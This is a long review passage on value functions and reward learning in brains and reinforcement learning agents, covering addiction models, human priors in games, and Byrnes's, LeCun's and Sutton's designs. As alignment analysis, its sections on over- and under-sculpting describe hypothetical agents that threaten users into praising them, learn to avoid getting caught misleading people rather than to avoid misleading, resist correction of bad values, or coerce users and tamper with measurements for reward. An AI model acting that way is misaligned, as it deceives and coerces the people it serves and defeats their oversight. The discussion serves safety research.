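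δ = max(r + γ·V(next state) − V(current state) + D, D)

With an ordinary reward, the error shrinks to zero as the prediction improves, and the value stops rising. With the drug, the error is never less than D. If D is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, each use raises the value by at least 0.05, so 100 uses raise it by at least 5. Because the value never levels off, the drug in the model eventually outweighs almost any penalty. Bootstrapping also passes the inflated value back to the places and habits that lead to the drug.

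This resembles the runaway estimates of Q-learning agents, except that here experience makes the error worse instead of correcting it. But the model also predicts that blocking should fail with drugs. If cocaine always produces a positive error, rats should always learn about a second signal that comes with it. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking did occur. Cocaine therefore doesn't seem to produce an error that learning can never cancel, at least not in the simple way Redish proposed. Gambling addiction is also hard for the model to explain, because a slot machine affects the brain through the ordinary experience of winning and losing, not chemically as a drug does.

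Healthy people can update some values at once when their bodily needs change, but ventromedial damage can impair this ability. After eating their fill of one food, healthy people switch to others without having to learn by trial and error that the first has lost its appeal. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the same food, according to Schneider and Koenigs and to Messimeris and colleagues.

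Human value judgments are less robust when the food itself changes. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a clinic and eat as much as they liked of ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks. The meals offered on the two diets were matched for calories, sugar, fat and fibre. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate about 500 more calories a day and gained nearly a kilogram, although they rated the two diets as about equally pleasant.

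This may be a failure of the reward rather than the value function, because evolution made rich food pleasant when it was scarce. Someone who expects to enjoy a third slice of cake, and does enjoy it, has made an accurate forecast. In Redish's account of addiction, by contrast, the forecast exceeds any reward the drug delivers. Sutskever's exceptions may therefore include errors in both the reward and the forecast, and a better value function would correct only those in the forecast.

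These exceptions arise where robustness matters most. Casinos and food companies can try many versions of a product and keep the ones that people choose most often. This tests human values in much the same way as a search for high-scoring plans would, and people often fail the test.

### How much of fast learning is prior knowledge

People learn new video games far faster than most artificial agents, and coped better when researchers simplified familiar Atari games. A better value function might explain this, but so might prior knowledge, such as what ladders and keys are for. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of such knowledge in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) by removing the cues that let people use it.

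They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids dangers and collects a key to reach a goal. They also made versions with the same layout and rules but different graphics. Some versions replaced recognizable objects with plain coloured blocks or gave them misleading appearances. Others hid which surfaces the character could stand on, or drew objects of the same kind differently so that players couldn't apply what they had learned about one to another. New players tried each version online.

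Human players finished the original game in about two minutes, but took more than twenty when the cues about objects were all hidden at once. An artificial agent that explores out of curiosity needed about four million actions to solve the original game, or about 37 hours of play. Hiding what the objects were made little difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of them.

The agent took about 1,100 times as long as people did on the original game. Without the cues, people took ten times as long, which still left them about 110 times as fast as the agent. Familiar cues therefore explain much of the human advantage, but not all of it.

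The remaining factor of 110 does not measure the human value function. Even in the hardest version, players knew they were in a game, that keys move a character and that a game has a goal. They could also remember where they had died and plan a different route. The factor also depends on the agent, which was early by today's standards. A more efficient agent would shrink the gap even if the players did no better.

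The factor of ten reflects value estimates as well as knowledge. A player who sees flames expects to lose a life there, and that expectation is a value estimate. Replacing the flames with a plain block removes both the knowledge and the estimate. But players had this estimate before they started the game, which is a different advantage from learning new values quickly.

### The learner driver

The same applies to a teenager learning to drive. After years as a passenger, pedestrian and perhaps cyclist, the teenager knows before the first lesson that drifting toward oncoming traffic is bad. The ten-hour figure, which Sutskever credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, leaves out everything the learner has seen on roads since childhood.

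Ten hours is also on the low side. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency says people who pass the driving test average about 45 hours of lessons and 20 hours of private practice. That is still far less practice than artificial drivers get. But for most of those hours, an instructor comments on mistakes and can use the brakes, so the learner is not relying on an internal sense alone.

A learner driver can see at once that the car is too close to the kerb, but finds it harder to judge their driving as a whole. In *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?* (Svenson, 1981), 93% of the American students placed themselves in the more skilful half of the study's participants. Drivers this overconfident could still judge accurately from moment to moment, and such judgments may be all that a learner needs to improve.

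Rare situations are a harder test of human value judgments. Damasio describes a patient with ventromedial damage who drove to the laboratory over icy roads. A driver ahead skidded, panicked, braked and slid into a ditch. The patient calmly crossed the same patch of ice by following the correct procedure. The urge to brake helps drivers on dry roads but can be disastrous on ice, so it is a clear human example of a value that fails under distribution shift. The patient did better on the ice despite having a damaged value system, but the same patient needed half an hour to compare two appointment dates.

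No experiment has yet separated the quality of people's value estimates from the knowledge they bring to a task. Researchers could try this by teaching a game without familiar cues to healthy people and to patients with ventromedial damage, and asking them throughout how likely they are to succeed. They could then compare the forecasts with the results, as they do for a language model's critic. If the two groups forecast equally well at the start but the patients fell behind as the game changed, that would suggest the groups differ in how they update values. If both groups learned equally fast, the human advantage in such games would have to come mostly from something other than value updating.

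## Designs for more stable and human-like value functions

People may learn fast because evolution gave them better rewards to learn from, rather than because they forecast reward better. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has described in detail how innate rewards could train a human value function. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have proposed complete agents that also combine rewards with values learned over a lifetime. Other researchers have borrowed smaller ideas from the brain and tested them in existing agents.

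### How genes might specify a social desire

Sutskever told Patel that it is easy to see how evolution could make people want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal and genes can connect the sensor to the dopamine neurons. It is much harder to see how evolution could make people want to be well regarded, because no sensor detects social standing and much of the brain has to work it out. Sutskever had considered whether evolution rewards activity at a fixed location in the cortex, but he rejected this because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

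Byrnes bases his answer on the division of the brain into two subsystems in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala. Its output is useless at birth and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains instincts specified by the genome and supplies the rewards. The genome can't attach a reward directly to the neurons that represent colleagues, because learning determines which neurons those will be.

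The Steering Subsystem has crude senses of its own. A mouse's brainstem can detect an expanding dark blob overhead and make the mouse run, even if the mouse has never learned what a bird is. Human brainstems have similar detectors for faces and small things that scuttle.

Learned predictors connect the two subsystems. Each takes activity in the Learning Subsystem as input and predicts one innate reaction, such as flinching or laughing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs Convergent Research, explained the process to Patel in *Adam Marblestone* (December 2025). When a person flinches at something small and dark rushing toward them, a predictor learns which activity in the cortex came just before the flinch, including activity in the neurons for "spider". The same neurons respond to the word "spider", so the person will also react when told there is a spider on their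 back, even without training on that situation.

A desire for respect could develop in the same way. The brainstem detects simple cues of a friendly face or voice, and the predictors learn which concepts go with them. Marblestone can then feel ashamed at the thought that LeCun might hear him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast, even though podcasts are too recent for evolution to have shaped a specific response to them.

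### How a new idea acquires value

One of the predictors forecasts valence, or how good or bad the current thought is overall. This predictor is the closest thing in Byrnes's account to a value function, and it learns by bootstrapping or something similar. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Some invented numbers show how this could happen.

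Before Bob first drinks wine, the idea of wine has a value of 0. He enjoys his first glass, and the Steering Subsystem gives a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the value rises to 0.5, and a second glass raises it to 0.75. A friend then mentions that a shop around the corner sells wine. This changes Bob's beliefs, not his desires, but the thought of going to the shop now includes the idea of wine, so the plan can immediately get a value near 0.75 even though Bob has never been to the shop.

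In this way, a value function over thoughts can give sensible values to plans the person has never tried, as long as familiar ideas keep their meaning in the new plan. But their meaning may change, as when a plan to drink wine before driving contains the same idea and seems attractive unless Bob also thinks of the danger.

To explain Bob's pride, Byrnes proposes an innate "Approval Reward", which people receive when they think that someone they admire feels good about them. Because Bob finds wine exciting, he comes to admire people who know a lot about it. He can then get this reward by imagining how other connoisseurs would see him, so knowing about wine becomes part of his self-image. Byrnes is still unsure how some of this works.

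A related reward, which Byrnes named in *Social drives 1* (2025), makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. It needs a signal that one is thinking about a person, and this signal has to persist when nobody is around. Suppose the signal starts at 1 for thoughts of a friend, and the predictor that produces it learns from every such thought, even when the person is alone. If the brainstem's detectors output 0 each time and the step size is 0.1, the signal falls to 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 after 20 thoughts, and compassion for absent friends would fade within days.

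In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that the brain changes a predictor's learning rate to stop it from learning when its training signal is misleading. The predictor learns when a person is actually present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still produces its output. This would make the estimate more stable.

Stability can also preserve a mistake, because a predictor's output can trigger the reaction it predicts. If the thought of a spider is enough to cause panic, the panic seems to confirm the prediction, and thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not correct it.

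### Evidence for the two subsystems

Marblestone reviews the evidence in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect evolution to have put many specialized instincts. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations.

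Songbirds provide the best evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note came out closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

These findings fit Byrnes's account, but they also fit other theories that allow for many innate rewards. Marblestone calls Byrnes's account "far from validated in its details" and thinks a proper test would take very large brain-mapping projects. Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the predictors but calls his specific social circuits speculative. He also says AI researchers have not yet invented the brain's learning algorithm, so nobody has built an agent that could test the whole account.

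The closest thing to a machine test is a 2012 computational model of vision by Shimon Ullman and colleagues. The model starts with an innate cue for detecting when one object moves another. It uses this cue to learn what hands look like, then uses hands to learn where people are looking. A simple innate signal can therefore train a much more complex concept, at least in perception, but nobody has yet shown this for a concept like friendship.

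Marblestone's emphasis differs a little from Sutskever's. Machine learning researchers usually choose mathematically simple training signals, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many specific signals for different brain areas and stages of development, which together act like a curriculum. If so, the learner driver's advantage over a machine comes partly from what the driver's brain rewards, and a machine that copied only the brain's method of forecasting reward would lack that part of the advantage.

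### Correcting values too much or too little

Improving the reward doesn't settle how closely values should follow it. Suppose an agent's reward includes praise from its users. The more accurately its value function predicts praise, the higher the value it will give to threatening users until they praise the agent. Such a value function could stay accurate in new situations, remain stable and rank every plan correctly by reward, so it would be robust but still dangerous.

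Byrnes calls this over-sculpting in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Under-sculpting is the opposite failure, in which values stop adjusting too early and remain tied to whatever the agent learned first. The CoinRun agent that valued the end of the level is an example. A few training levels with the coin elsewhere largely corrected it, so in that case the agent needed more adjustment.

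Byrnes doubts that there is a good moment for developers to stop updating an agent's values, because the agent may learn the bad version of a value first. An agent that misleads people gets a bad reaction only when they notice, so it would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people". Stopping early would then preserve the wrong value.

Byrnes therefore considers ways to block some updates and allow others. Developers could look inside a network for a concept such as human flourishing, give it a very high value and prevent any other value from becoming as strong. An agent could also protect its own values, like a person who never tries cigarettes for fear of getting hooked. But an agent with bad values could do the same to avoid correction. The brain's variable learning rate is another way to block updates selectively.

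Blocking updates need not make an agent much less capable. An agent that plans by predicting consequences can use new knowledge without changing its values. Agents that rely more on habits would lose more capability, because their habits depend on the updates.

The harder problem is that fixed values refer to concepts, and concepts change as an agent learns. When people consider whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. The concept seems to extend easily to new cases because people's moral reactions guide how they apply it. An AI with a fixed concept and no such reactions might extend it in ways that people would find absurd.

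One reader of *Perils* replied that language models can already reason sensibly about unusual moral cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture and argument rather than instinct. For most of history, for example, people lived beside slaves without objecting. Byrnes's post anticipates the point about language models, noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so strange scenarios are not necessarily new to a model. Today's models don't settle the question, because it concerns situations nobody has written about.

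Byrnes has since changed part of the argument. *Perils* includes a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being offers Byrnes a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would know. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour would learn to accept such offers, because it loses nothing unless someone catches it. In 2025 Byrnes attributed part of the difference between himself and such an AI to blocked updates, but in the 2026 *Notes* he attributes it to what the reward responds to, which in his case is the belief that the aliens are happy. He now thinks that blocking updates alone produces phobias and risk aversion, not kindness.

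*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* leans toward letting the agent keep updating its values, as people do, and relying on its foresight to protect the ones it cares about. Byrnes says this is far short of a finished plan. Separate experiments on over-optimized reward models and CoinRun agents support the two halves of the dilemma, but none has tested a rule for deciding which updates to block.

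### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* makes the division between reward and value explicit. It works with costs, so lower is better. An intrinsic cost, which learning cannot change, measures the agent's immediate discomfort. A trainable critic forecasts the intrinsic cost that will follow later. To choose actions, the agent imagines a sequence of them, uses a world model to predict the resulting states, and adjusts the actions to reduce

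F = Σₜ [IC(sₜ) + TC(sₜ)]

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate. The agent trains the critic from memory by comparing stored states with the intrinsic costs that came after them. Suppose an empty battery costs a robot 1, and a battery at 10% was followed by an empty one in six cases out of ten. The critic learns to give a battery at 10% a cost of 0.6, and the robot starts to avoid that state before anything has gone wrong.

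Fixing the intrinsic cost keeps the source of the training signal stable, but it doesn't make the critic accurate in new situations. Planning also relies on the ranking of options, and the search can choose options that rank highly only because of errors in the world model or the critic. The robot policies that exploited image-based critics had the same problem with less planning.

Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves its alignment problem unsolved. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include drives that make an agent pleasant to people, but doesn't specify a cost function that would reliably do so. The critic could also come to favour something other than what its designers intended the cost to measure. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes adds that an AI probably needs something like curiosity to become intelligent, but doesn't need compassion, since some highly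 capable people lack the usual social instincts. Developers who include only the drives that improve performance would therefore leave out the ones that matter most for safety.

Tests so far cover only parts of the design. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. The robot planned by comparing the model's predictions with a picture of the goal, so the experiment used neither an intrinsic cost nor a trained critic. The result supports the idea of planning with a learned model under distribution shift, but the experiment did not test whether the values would be robust.

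*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, a later study that LeCun co-authored, comes closer. It trains the model's internal representation so that the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other, much as in the maze networks that stopped values from leaking through walls. This improved planning, but only on simple control tasks with a given goal.

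### Sutton's agents that never stop learning

LeCun's critic could keep learning throughout the agent's life. Sutton requires this of every part of the agent. The Alberta Plan, which he published with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski in 2022, describes an agent whose perception, policy, value function and world model all learn at every moment, with no separate training phase. The agent uses the same methods throughout its life.

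The plan deals with distribution shift by correcting values after the world has changed. Take the robot from the beginning that expects to open 95% of doors but can open only 10% in a new building. If it tries 20 doors and updates its estimate each time with a step size of 0.1, its estimate falls on average to

0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.20

With fixed weights, it would still be 0.95. But continual learning can't help with the first door, and it is useless if the first mistake is fatal. A person can sense danger in an unfamiliar place, and Sutton's method, like any other, has to get that ability from generalization.

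The plan also depends on networks that keep their plasticity, and Sutton helped develop a method that preserves it by resetting little-used units. Another obstacle is that deep reinforcement learning usually needs a replay buffer. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood trained agents that use each experience once and discard it. Earlier attempts at this were often unstable. The new agents limit the size of each update so that it doesn't overshoot its target, and they learned about as efficiently as standard methods on simulated robots and Atari games.

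This is good evidence for stability during training but weaker evidence for lifelong learning, because the tasks did not keep changing as a deployed agent's would. Sutton's more recent proposal, an architecture called OaK, would have agents invent their own subproblems and learn a value function for each, but he says it still requires a reliable method of continual deep learning. Marblestone similarly wrote in Asterisk that no current AI was capable of fully continuous learning.

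Sutskever shares some of this vision. He described a future superintelligence to Patel as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to build AI that learns as well as people do.

Agents that learn in the world also need rewards from it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton suggest using measurable signals, such as health data or exam results, and user feedback to decide which ones matter. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objects that an agent could get more reward by coercing the users or interfering with the measurements. More learning would make this more likely. Continual learning keeps an agent's values up to date with its reward, so it protects people only if the reward is right.

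### Learning a whole distribution of returns

Some ideas from the brain don't require a new kind of agent. Dopamine neurons in mice seem to represent a range of possible rewards, and machine learning had a similar method before this was discovered. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced C51, a version of DQN that predicts the probability of each of 51 possible returns instead of their average. When C51 bootstraps, it discounts each possible return in the next state and adds the reward. If the possible returns are whole numbers, the reward is 1 and the discount is 0.9, a return of 5 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so half its probability goes to 5 and half to 6.

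On 57 Atari games, C51's median score was 178% of a human tester's, compared with 79% for DQN. C51 still chose the action with the highest average return, so it didn't directly use what it had learned about risk. In 2019 Clare Lyle, Bellemare and Pablo Samuel Castro proved that in many settings with value tables or linear functions, an agent that learns the full distribution of returns behaves exactly like one that learns only averages. C51's advantage must therefore come mostly from how predicting the distribution trains a neural network.

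The later success of HL-Gauss, which trains ordinary values by classification, supports this explanation. It also spreads its prediction over many fixed values, and it improves scores even though it isn't trained to learn the true distribution of returns. The Atari results show that these methods learn well in familiar games, but not that a distribution learned in one game level would be accurate in another.

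### Several time horizons

An agent can also learn several values for the same action, each with a different discount. William Fedus and colleagues tested this in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). People and animals often discount a reward that is t steps away by about 1/(1 + t), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. No single discount factor γ behaves like this, but an average over all of them does:

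∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

A network that estimates values for many discounts can therefore combine them into a human-like value estimate. An agent that did this outperformed Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, in most of the 19 Atari games tested. However, an agent that learned values for all the discounts but acted on only one did about as well. As with distributions, the benefit seems to come mostly from better features, and little of it from imitating human impatience.

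DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) used different horizons for different policies and learned during training which policy to follow. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. It also explored differently from earlier agents, so its success can't be attributed to the horizons alone. Even with several horizons, it learned much more slowly than people do, needing 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to beat the benchmark in Skiing.

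### Drives that weaken when satisfied

Sutskever called people "semi-RL agents" because emotions make them tire of one reward and pursue another. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already formalized this idea as homeostatic reinforcement learning. The agent has an internal level, such as stored energy, and a set point at which it is satisfied. Its drive grows with the distance between the two, and its reward is how much an action reduces the drive. If the drive is the squared distance, the set point is 10, the agent starts at 4 and each meal adds 3, then the first meal gives a reward of 27, the second 9 and the third −9.

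| Meal | Level before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | +27 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | +9 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 |

An agent that wants only a limited amount of food has a reason to stop once it has enough, so it has less reason to go to extremes than an agent that wants as much as possible. The limit also caps how much the agent can expect to gain from a plan it overrates, as long as the critic's estimates stay within the limit. But the agent might still take drastic steps to make sure its food supply never runs out.

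The best machine test of separate value learners is *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), by Zack Dulberg and colleagues. Simulated agents had to keep several internal levels near their set points. Some used one network for all their needs, and others had a separate value learner for each need. The agents with separate learners explored more without being programmed to, coped better when the environment changed and handled larger numbers of needs. When one need becomes urgent, it can determine what the agent does without the agent relearning the others. This supports the design under one kind of distribution shift, though the worlds were small and the researchers chose the needs.

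A comment on *Value loading in the human brain* argues against giving a powerful AI such drives. It argues that a robot should have no innate desire to recharge its battery, because it can recharge as a means to whatever its supervisor wants. Any desire beyond that could conflict with the supervisor's wishes.

### Whether simple values are more robust

Sutskever gave Patel a more general reason why emotions might work so well. He thinks complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful in more situations. Human emotions come mostly from earlier mammals, and he thinks they may be simple enough for people to map out completely.

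A small example shows why he could be right. Suppose the true value of a state x is x, and an agent estimates it as 1.0, 2.2 and 2.9 for x = 1, 2 and 3. The best straight line predicts 9.6 for x = 10, close to the true value. A quadratic curve fits all three estimates exactly but predicts −6.2. However, if x is the number of portions on a plate, the true value stops rising once a person is full, and the line predicts far too high a value for large x. A simple rule generalizes well when its form still fits the new situation. Hunger may be a simple rule that misleads people because food is no longer scarce.

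Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether simpler critics are better. Agents did better with a critic cut down to its first two layers than with the full one, but a critic that wrote out its reasoning was more accurate on unfamiliar problems than a simpler one. Neither experiment varied simplicity alone.

Whether emotions are simple is also debatable. A reply to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* argues that AI research has an old prejudice that emotions are primitive and thoughts are sophisticated. Byrnes's account suggests a compromise. The innate part of shame could be a fairly simple reaction, while the learned predictor that triggers it draws on everything a person knows about colleagues and reputations. The innate reaction would then be stable, but most of the generalization would come from the learned predictor.

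Sutskever has not said whether Safe Superintelligence is trying to build anything like this. He told Patel that the company had a different technical approach, based on ideas about generalization, and had made good progress over the previous year. The company had published no research by its second anniversary in 2026, so outsiders can't compare its method with these designs.
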